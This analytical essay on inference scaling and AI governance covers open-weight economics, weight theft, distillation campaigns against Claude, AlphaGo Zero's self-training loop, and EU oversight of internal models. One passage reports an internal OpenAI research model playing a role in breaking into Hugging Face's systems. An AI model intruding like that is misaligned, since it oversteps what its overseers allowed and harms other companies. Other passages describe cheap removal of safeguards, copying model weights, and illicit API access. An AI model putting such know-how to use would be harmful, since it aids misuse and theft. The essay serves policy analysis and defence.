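The share of the total cost that someone saves by getting the weights for nothing is

share saved = development cost ÷ (development cost + number of tasks × inference cost per task)

Suppose that developing an equivalent model would cost $500 million:

| Number of tasks | Inference cost per task | Total inference cost | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $0.01 | $100 million | 83% |
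| 10 billion | $1 | $10 billion | 4.8% |
| 100 | $0.01 | $1 | Over 99.99% |
| 100 | $1 | $100 | Over 99.99% |

Getting a model's weights for free saves a company $500 million in development costs, whether each task costs a cent or a dollar to run. But a company that plans to run ten billion tasks at a dollar each needs $10 billion for inference, and a company with that much money could probably afford to develop its own model. Stealing one would give it only a small advantage over its competitors.

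But most users of open-weight models would never have developed their own. They would otherwise pay for a closed model, so they save the seller's margin. By the estimates for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent less than a fifth of its revenue on serving customers. If a closed model costs $1 per task to run and its developer charges $5, someone who can run an equally good open-weight model for $1 saves $4 per task. The real saving is usually smaller, because open models are rarely as good and a small user can't keep its chips as busy as a large company can. It still grows with use, so open weights matter to customers when inference is costly, even if they matter little to developers, as Ord's argument suggests.

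### When a hundred tasks are enough

Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few tasks done, such as someone looking for information about chemical or biological weapons. For a hundred tasks, inference is a trivial part of the total cost even at a dollar per task, and it would still be cheap at a hundred dollars per task.

Inference scaling also gives such a person more models to choose from. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP if it used 10,000 times as much inference. A task that normally cost one cent would then cost $100, and a hundred such tasks would cost $10,000. The weaker model might be free to download, in which case the person would not need to steal one.

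That example is close to the limit of what inference can do, because it replaces a thousandfold increase in training, the most that Villalobos and Atkinson usually expected from combining several techniques. Extra inference also helps most when the model can check its work, as AISI's results on medical conversations suggested. An agent attacking a computer system quickly learns whether an attempt succeeded, while a person asking about biology may have no safe or quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one. The exception therefore probably matters more for hacking than for biological weapons, although biological weapons could do much more harm.

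The cost of inference could still be a barrier. At the price of o3's larger ARC-AGI run, a hundred tasks would have cost $456,000. A terrorist group with a stolen model might have struggled to pay for much output or to assemble the chips. If fewer people could use a powerful model at full strength, it would also be less likely that one of them is reckless. But by 2026, AISI's long attempts at cyber tasks cost about $10 each on average. That price would stop few people from running a hundred tasks, though it would still limit someone who wanted to run thousands of agents for months. If governments steal models from one another, those with the most chips would have the advantage, which is another reason for the United States to care about chip exports.

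Inference scaling may also make weights easier to steal. A developer that gets more of its performance from long reasoning can use a smaller model, which takes up less storage. One proposed defence is to limit how much data can leave the data centre where the weights are stored. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy it. A model a tenth of the size would take ten days, which leaves the developer much less time to notice the theft.

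### What open weights offer, and to whom

Downloading a model may be the only practical way for countries with few AI chips to control one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offered the processors that AI needs. A country without these processors can run a small open-weight model on ordinary servers and adapt it to local languages and institutions. It doesn't have to send its citizens' data to a foreign company, and no foreign company can cut off its access to the model.

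The same freedom lets people remove a model's safeguards. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers did this with extra training that cost less than 20 cents. The same method also worked on a closed model, because its developer let customers train it further. Under the EU's rules, someone who modifies a model counts as its developer only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards takes far too little compute to qualify. The developer of a closed model can at least watch for misuse and withdraw access, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

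Gomes thinks restricting open-weight models would push people towards smuggled chips, informal channels and suppliers beyond the reach of regulators. That is a good argument against trying to suppress models already in circulation. It is weaker for unreleased models, whose developers can still decide whether the benefits justify the risk.

Ord expects inference scaling to reduce both the benefits and the risks of open weights, apart from his exception, but the two are unlikely to fall equally. A health service needs a lot of inference to help millions of patients, and the countries that would gain most from a free model often have the fewest chips. The worst kinds of misuse may need very little inference. A university would also benefit from running an open model at length on one hard research problem, and large-scale spam or fraud would become more expensive. Even so, if the most serious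 risks come from small numbers of tasks, high inference costs will reduce the benefits of open weights more than the dangers.

### What attackers used in 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. The attackers ran models as agents, using software that other people had written to test companies' defences with permission. The agency said the attacks cost little because this software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which other software sends requests to a model.

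The NCSC found that the agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. One of them was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. But the agents exploited familiar weaknesses with tools that typical attackers already had, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw. They were also easy to detect, although future versions may be harder to detect.

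This is some evidence against relying on inference costs for protection, because attackers could afford to run open models against many targets, which is the kind of large-scale use that high costs should discourage. It has little bearing on Ord's exception, though, which concerns someone who spends heavily on a few difficult tasks. The NCSC describes cheap attacks on poorly defended organisations, and its findings include no evidence that criminals have matched the best closed models by running a weaker open one for a very long time.

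The best open models that run on a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less, so the best open models of any size must be at least as close. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold in a year. At Ruiloba Portilla's rates, someone running an open model could make up for that difference with roughly 6 to 10 times as much inference, as long as the gains don't level off. The true figure is probably higher because developers also improve their algorithms during the year. For an attacker with one valuable target, even 100 times the inference might be worth buying, particularly as prices keep falling.

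### Stealing access instead of weights

An attacker who buys illicit access to a closed model can use the developer's chips as well as its weights, so this access becomes more attractive as inference becomes more expensive. If a hard task takes $50 of computing, someone with stolen weights has to pay $50 each time, while someone using another customer's account leaves that customer or the developer to pay.

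Flat-rate subscriptions, which can already lose money on heavy users, add to the problem. According to a joint advisory by three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The agencies also describe a grey market of intermediaries, or "transfer stations", that help customers get around regional restrictions and make their requests hard to trace. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of another outlet's story, mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer.

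Anthropic has also accused Chinese laboratories of sending their customers' requests to its Claude models and presenting the answers as their own. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports that the practice exposed sensitive military and government data. If the accusation is true, a laboratory short of chips could use Anthropic's chips to serve some of its customers while collecting material to train its next model.

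Access is easier to protect than weights in one way, because a developer can close an account but can't recover a stolen file. But the developer has to give many people access to make money, whereas it can keep its weights from nearly everyone, and this makes access harder to protect. It therefore has to monitor how people use the service to distinguish heavy users from customers who are reselling or copying the model.

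Limiting access to the best models may help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. All but one involved the company's less powerful models. The exception was a case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. Anthropic can only describe misuse it has detected, and it chose which cases to publish, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Still, it would make sense for a competitor to try harder than a fraudster to reach the strongest model, since an older one may be enough for fraud.

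### Why reasoning traces are valuable

A reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The trace is often more valuable to a competitor than the answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, from which another model can learn almost nothing about how to solve the problem. The trace shows how the model divided the problem into steps, noticed a mistake and tried something else, and training on many traces can teach a weaker model to work in the same way.

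Copying a trace also saves the cost of finding it. If a laboratory's own model solves a difficult problem once in 100 attempts, at $1 per attempt, the laboratory spends about $100 to get one correct trace. If a competitor's model usually solves the problem at the first attempt, and the competitor charges $5 per attempt, the laboratory can get a correct trace for about $5. It also avoids much of the research needed to make a model reason well.

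Developers hide full reasoning traces partly to keep competitors from training on them. When OpenAI introduced o1, it gave users a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the unedited reasoning. When traces are hidden, customers pay for tokens they can't read and are less able to spot a flawed argument. Outside researchers also have more difficulty studying how a model reached a dangerous or dishonest answer. The protection is only partial because a competitor can still train on the final answers. The US agencies list attempts to extract hidden reasoning among the more advanced methods of copying.

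Successful distillation weakens Ord's argument about the value of weights, because it moves an ability from expensive inference into the weights. If a distilled model can do for one cent what previously took $1 of reasoning, the share of the cost of ten billion tasks saved by free weights rises from 4.8% back to 83%. Distilled models tend to perform worse in real work than on benchmarks, so the weights may not regain all of this value. But many people could afford to run such a model, and its developer might release it with open weights.

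### Copying on a large scale

Developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller ones. Anthropic accepts this as legitimate in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), but objects to competitors distilling Claude in breach of its terms of service. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do so. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about Alibaba that Anthropic sent to US senators in June. Anthropic called Alibaba's alleged campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

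The accusations grew in September, when the US agencies published their warning about six companies on the 8th and Anthropic published its misuse report on the 10th. Anthropic's report attributed campaigns to seven laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that the figure for Alibaba alone had reached 151 million exchanges.

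| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges, 25,000 accounts |
| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens |
| September | Anthropic | Seven laboratories | 151 million exchanges for Alibaba |

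In the June figures, accounts averaged about 1,160 exchanges each between April and June, or roughly 13 a day. An ordinary customer could easily have that many, which helps explain why a developer has to look for patterns across many accounts.

Chinese officials and commentators reject the accusations. China's commerce ministry said the US government's claims had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said distillation is common throughout the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to preserve a monopoly. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and most of the numbers come from its own records. But even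 if distillation is common, that doesn't settle whether these companies used false accounts to apply it to Claude.

It is harder to know how much the copying helped. The US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. Some of their evidence is hard to interpret. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1 first appeared, so they may mean later versions. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download.

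The amount of text also suggests that copying plays a more limited role. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 755 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on around 15.6 trillion, about 20 times as many. That much copied text could not replace pre-training, but it could supply a large part of post-training, which needs far less data and is where models learn to reason. Copying would therefore help a company most if it already had a good base model, as Alibaba and DeepSeek did. None of the published figures measure how much worse their models would have been without copying.

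Anthropic warns that a model trained on another model's answers probably won't keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a laboratory that copies Claude's answers about programming has no particular reason to copy its refusals to help with weapons. If the laboratory then releases the weights, people can run the model wherever they like, and Anthropic can't cut them off by closing their accounts.

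The US agencies want American companies to share information about suspicious accounts, since a copier can spread its requests over several developers and cloud services. They also recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. A developer that did this would risk giving worse answers to honest customers it had mistaken for copiers, and those customers might not find out. The agencies report that copiers already test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures, so copiers may notice sooner than customers.

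## From AlphaGo Zero to unreleased models: inference used inside training

Developers distil their own models too, and they can do it repeatedly. A laboratory runs a model with a large amount of inference compute, trains it to give equally good answers with much less, then repeats the process with the improved model. Ord, following the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, calls this iterated distillation and amplification. Its best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go.

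### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a program with a single neural network. Given a board position, the network produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Its weights were random at first, so it played at random. DeepMind gave the program the rules of Go but no human games.

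Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation followed a sequence of moves and replies from the current position, choosing at every step the move with the highest

score = average result so far + bonus

The bonus was larger for moves that the network gave a high probability, and it shrank each time the search visited the move. The search therefore began with high-probability moves and then tried others. When a simulation reached a new position, the network evaluated it, and the program included that evaluation in the averages for the moves that led there. The best moves usually ended up with the most visits.

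Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B 10%. The search looks several moves ahead, finds that A loses a group of stones, and spends 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations on B, which gives B a search probability of 62.5%. Training then moves the network's probability for B from 10% towards 62.5%, so that next time the network favours B before any search.

The program played 25,000 games against itself in each round. For every position, it stored the search's recommendations and the eventual winner. Leaving out a small term that discourages very large weights, training then reduced

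error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. For each move, π is the probability recommended by the search and p is the probability given by the network, and the sum covers all the moves. The first term is smallest when the network predicts results correctly, and the second is smallest when its probabilities match those from the search.

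The better network then guided a better search, which produced better games to learn from. A new version took over generating these games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that each round improved the program slightly. The longest run lasted 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds by Ord's calculation.

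### What stayed in the weights

DeepMind then rated the program with its search, and also the network alone, which simply played the move with the highest probability:

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
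| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. The network alone should therefore win about 38% of games against AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics chips. Training had made the network nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, and anyone with a copy of the weights could play at that level using one network evaluation per move.

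The rating of 5,185 depends on both the trained weights and a search before every move. The same search would play badly if a random network guided it. Without the search, the rating falls by 2,130 points, which implies odds of more than 100,000 to one in favour of the version that searches. Training produced a strong network that took little compute to run, but the best play still needed a lot of inference.

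DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. A program that imitates people has little left to learn once it plays as well as they do, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search kept finding better moves for its network to copy. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so a similar loop might help them go beyond it.

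### The same loop with language

Ord's version starts with a model such as GPT-4o. The developer lets it reason at length, then trains a second model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning. The developer then lets the second model reason at length and trains a third in the same way.

A simpler plan is to have a reasoning model write training text for a new base model. The internet still holds about 30 times as much unused text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4, but Ord thinks good text is scarce. He expects this plan would mainly let developers resume scaling up pre-training, whereas the repeated loop could speed up progress much more.

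Mathematics and programming suit the loop because a computer can check the results. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts. In 20 attempts it has an 88% chance of finding at least one correct solution, and the developer can discard the failures. After training on many such solutions, the model might solve similar problems in 40% of attempts and harder ones within 20 attempts. It can't learn this way from problems it never solves.

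Ord suggests having a model write many drafts of an essay, edit them heavily and keep the best. The result depends on how well the judge can tell good drafts from bad ones. If 10% of drafts are good, and the judge approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, only a third of the approved drafts will be good, though that is still better than 10%. But if the bad drafts pass because they share a fault the judge misses, such as invented sources that look real, training will teach the model that fault, and further rounds could make it worse.

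Go avoids this problem because the rules determine who won, and a program can simulate any sequence of moves exactly. For language models, Ord warns that distillation might stop helping after a few rounds, or that each round might need a larger model or take too long. If a language model needed as many rounds as AlphaGo Zero and each took a week, the process would last 22 years. As of October 2025, Ord had not yet seen a laboratory make the loop work for language models.

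### The cost of reinforcement learning

Developers already use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and Ord thinks it uses compute very inefficiently. His essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), measures how much information a model receives in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. In pre-training, each token provides up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits later on. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it finds out whether its answer was right. If its chance of success is q, that result provides on average

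information = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information when the model succeeds 50% of the time, and only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. Even one bit per 10,000 tokens is 30,000 times less than the 3 bits per token from pre-training, and an agent's task can take a million tokens. Ord estimates an overall reduction of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times.

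Ord acknowledges that these are limits on what a model could learn, and that the bit it gets may be unusually useful. Whether a proof works, for example, matters more than the exact wording of an internet comment. The results of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games contain at most 29 million bits, less than 4 megabytes, but the network also learned from the search's recommendations at every position. A language model that trains on complete reasoning traces similarly learns from every token. His argument therefore applies more to finding good traces than to distilling them.

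Charts OpenAI published for o1 provide more direct evidence. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two kinds of scaling using a version of these charts that marks relative amounts of compute. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the exam score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times the inference would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning.

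Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before the gains that needed little extra compute ran out.

Epoch AI replied that the estimate rests on few data points and that methods have probably improved since o1. It cited a much smaller-scale comparison in which one method gained more than twice as much as another from the same increase in compute. If OpenAI's models doubled their gain from the same increase in compute, reinforcement learning would match inference, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100.

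### Signs that laboratories are doing this

Outsiders have mostly indirect evidence about how developers use inference in training. Ruiloba Portilla compared models with their compute-optimal size, the number of weights that should give the best predictions for a fixed amount of training compute. Relative to that size, models have shrunk by about 42% a year, and developers have trained them on more text to compensate. Smaller models need less compute to generate training data.

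Smaller models also make it cheaper to serve customers, so developers would have had reason to shrink their models anyway. Ruiloba Portilla also cites research that found a size below which models can't learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, which could limit how far developers can shrink them. He concludes that the conditions for the loop are in place, but that he can't tell from his data whether anyone is running it.

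Developers have described parts of the process. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 describes something close to a single round. The company had a partly trained version write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, and used them to train its base model again. OpenAI's launch charts indicate that o3 received about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and Ord mentions reports that o1 may have written training data for o3. According to Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Anthropic has written that it uses existing Claude models to help develop new ones, which could mean writing training data or programming experiments. These accounts make one or two rounds of the loop seem likely, far fewer than the more than 1,000 that AlphaGo Zero went through.

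### Results from unreleased models in 2026

Several major AI discoveries of 2026 came from unreleased models. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes an internal model that took less than half an hour to find the origin of the unexplained "seed" numbers in US cryptography standards.

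In November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers (The Quantum Insider, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, 2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic published four papers of an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers (The Record, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026).

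Internal models had been ahead of public ones before. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic's staff used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still in training. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a six-month lead equals about 7 points.

The size of the lead in 2026 is harder to judge, because measuring it would require giving a public model the same problems, software and token budget. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture came on the third day of a run, so long inference probably accounts for some of that success. Publicly available models have made discoveries too. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) discusses one that came from Anthropic's Fable models.

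A finished proof is also almost no evidence of how the developer trained the model. A larger pre-training run, ordinary reinforcement learning or repeated distillation could each have produced a model capable of it. The loop should work first in mathematics, because computers can check many of the answers, so these results fit Ord's scenario. But developers also choose mathematics for ordinary reinforcement learning, for the same reason.

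### Whether it brings more capable AI sooner

Ord argues that progress could speed up because a round of the loop could take much less time than a new pre-training run, and the gains would stay in the weights. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he wrote that this might lead to "explosive growth in capabilities". But in *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he concluded that the poor returns from reinforcement learning lengthen the time to very capable AI. The two claims are compatible because the second is about the methods developers were then using, not the loop, which might not work.

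A further reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning tends to produce narrow skills. One DeepMind program played Go better than any person but could not have played noughts and crosses. When DeepMind trained programs on one Atari game, they usually became worse at learning another. Pre-training improves a model on thousands of subjects at once, whereas reinforcement learning mainly improves it on the tasks its developer has prepared. Repeated distillation might therefore produce a model far better than people at mathematics and programming while its other abilities improved slowly.

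That could still speed up AI research, which involves a lot of programming and many experiments with measurable results. According to Pistillo, OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. The discoveries of 2026 also make it harder to believe that reinforcement learning was about to stop producing gains, although longer inference may explain some of those discoveries. The loop seems likely to bring faster progress wherever computers can check the work. Whether it does the same for AI in general depends on how well skills learned on such work carry over to other tasks, which people at the laboratories are best placed to measure.

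### How far the European rules reach inside a laboratory

Gains from using inference during training can build up in models that nobody outside the company can try. Ord warns that policymakers might then not know whether progress was accelerating, and that the eventual release would be more of a shock.

Inference during training counts towards the EU's compute threshold. But the European Commission explains that the AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe has to notify the Commission soon after crossing the threshold, so the Commission should learn about the model before release. Pistillo calls it an open question how the Act applies to a model that a company keeps for its own use.

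The EU AI Act seems to cover some internal use of models. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include certain internal processes as well as sales through an API. Under Recital 97, a company also places its model on the market when it builds the model into a system that it puts into service. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argues that this covers internal models at the leading laboratories, because staff use them inside systems with tools and permissions.

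The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

Articles 2(6) and 2(8) are the main obstacles to this reading. The first excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and the second excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could argue that a model used only to write training data for its successor falls under both. If it succeeded, the Act would not cover the use of AI that could most increase capabilities out of public view. The argument would be weaker for a model that also did the company's legal or personnel work.

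It would also be weaker for a model like the one Physical Superintelligence used, because another company had access to it. Under Article 3(9), supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity can place it on the market even if the supplier charges nothing. But the customer would have to be in the EU.

The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Andrš quotes OpenAI's report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". An unreleased model had therefore affected another company.

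The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. Among other things, the Office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Lawyers told reporters that the Act doesn't cover such testing because of its research exemption, so the case may help settle how much internal use the Act covers.

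Even where the Act applies, the Office depends on what companies tell it. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. They don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. California's summaries of internal use don't depend on a model's release, but companies write those too.

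An open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute use and test results. For inference during training, that would mean checking how long a company's chips spent generating data and which models were trained on that data.

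## Proposals to oversee how models are run

Current laws mostly concern the compute used to build a model, so they don't provide the information needed to check how a company uses its chips. Researchers have proposed ways to get that information or act on it. *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi) suggests three rules for developers that sell access to their models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty tools for overseeing inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how much compute they use for research and how much for serving customers. The most restrictive proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team.

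| Proposal | What it measures | Who reports | What it could catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caparelli Piochi | Longest reasoning on sale, test results at that length, reasoning text | Developers that run models for customers | A model that becomes dangerous when it reasons for longer | More tests, and stored records of sensitive requests |
| Ansari | Depends on the tool, for example token counts or customer identity | Mostly developers and cloud providers | Ordinary misuse of commercial services | Privacy |
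| Dean and Larsen | Chip-hours for each purpose | AI companies, checked by auditors | Research disguised as other work | Logging and audits, and slower progress if a cap follows |
| MIRI's draft treaty | FLOP used in training and post-training | Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP | Large training runs and large changes to existing models | No new models above 10^24 FLOP |

### Declared budgets and reasoning logs

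Caparelli Piochi, a researcher at the French institute Inria, proposes that developers first declare the most reasoning a customer can buy in a single request to the model. Auditors could check this figure against technical specifications and logs. Developers would then test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum. AISI's results are a good reason to test at this level, and the tests would be affordable at about $10 for a long attempt.

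However, a limit on one call is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent can use on a task. An agent that makes 300 calls of 100,000 tokens each uses 30 million tokens, 300 times the declared maximum. Caparelli Piochi recognises that agents combine many calls, but the declaration covers only one. Declaring how many tokens one account can use in a day would be more useful. Providers already set limits of this kind. Ansari reports that Anthropic's highest standard tier allows up to 10 million input tokens a minute.

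Caparelli Piochi would add the rules to the EU's Code of Practice, but the Code's testing duties apply only to models in the AI Act's upper tier. DeepSeek-R1, the proposal's main example, falls below that tier's threshold, so its developer could ignore the testing rule unless the Commission designated it as an upper-tier model. The rules also don't cover distillation, which can give a small model new abilities without long reasoning. Caparelli Piochi would address distillation separately by having developers disclose where their training material came from.

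The third rule would require developers to store a model's full reasoning in high-risk uses and show it to auditors on request, including reasoning they hide from competitors. But the written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Developers would also have to disclose practices that make the written reasoning less reliable, such as letting a model do part of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Caparelli Piochi accepts that the logs are less useful when the text is inaccurate, and that researchers haven't solved this problem.

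### What commercial services can already do

Ansari searched the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon for tools that monitor inference, verify reports about it or restrict it. Each of the twenty tools got one of four ratings:

| Rating | Meaning | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Counting the tokens in each request |
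| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of further work | 2 | Hardware that certifies which model is running |
| Requires research | Key parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer |
| Speculative | Nobody uses it commercially | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

Ansari gives the top rating for the availability of the technology, and separately rates how well it would work against someone trying to get around it. Providers count tokens to bill their customers, so a regulator could soon require them to report the counts, but the regulator would still have to trust the companies' figures.

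Ansari assigned the ratings alone, then had a second person rate seven randomly chosen tools. They agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, and the second rater was more cautious both times. Ansari summarises the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones, and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Changing a single rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13, so the check offers only modest support for the ratings.

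The second rater did not assess how well the tools withstand an adversary, which matters more for policy. Ansari considered adversaries with different resources and in different roles, including customers who misuse a model and operators who run it for others. The table shows how many of the twenty tools Ansari considered adequate:

| Adversary's resources | Against a customer | Against an operator |
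|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

A state that runs models itself controls the machines that count tokens, filter answers and identify users. Ansari considers seventeen tools inadequate against such a state and three partly effective. Two of the three use cryptography, which a state might defeat by stealing the keys. The third limits how fast a customer can send requests. Rating it partly effective seems generous, because a provider can't limit how much a state uses its own chips.

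### Checking who the customer is

Some researchers want cloud providers to confirm who rents their AI chips or uses their models, keep records and report suspicious activity, as banks must do with their customers. These know-your-customer checks are simplest for training, where a few large customers rent thousands of chips for weeks. Inference has far more customers, and their software may send a constant stream of small requests. Providers can already trace a request to an account, but Ansari distinguishes this from confirming who is behind the account.

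Identity checks would have made it harder to open the 25,000 false accounts allegedly used to copy Claude on Alibaba's behalf. They would do less against resellers, who can pass the checks themselves and then forward other people's requests.

Ansari draws three lessons from the rules against money laundering. Very large-scale checks are workable if it is clear which companies must carry them out. Officials adjust reporting thresholds over time instead of fixing them in law, and they depend on international cooperation to follow money across borders. AI providers would similarly need to compare records, since a customer turned away by one can go to another. The checks would also burden honest customers, because a student or a small company would have to prove its identity to use a service that now needs only an email address and a payment card.

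### Counting research and customers separately

Dean and Larsen propose that each AI company log every job on its chips. The log would record how many chip-hours the job took, who started it, and, for inference, whether the output later went into training. The company would sort the jobs by purpose and publish the share of computing used for each, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as having little effect on its models' capabilities. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

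Disclosure is meant to make a second step possible, in which companies move compute away from capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
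| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They treat research and serving customers differently because research leads to more capable models, which can then speed up further research. Answering a customer's question doesn't do this unless the company trains on the answer. They therefore classify computation by its purpose. If a company runs a model to write training data or program experiments, that inference counts as capabilities research. The disclosures would include inference during training, which outsiders now have to estimate from hints.

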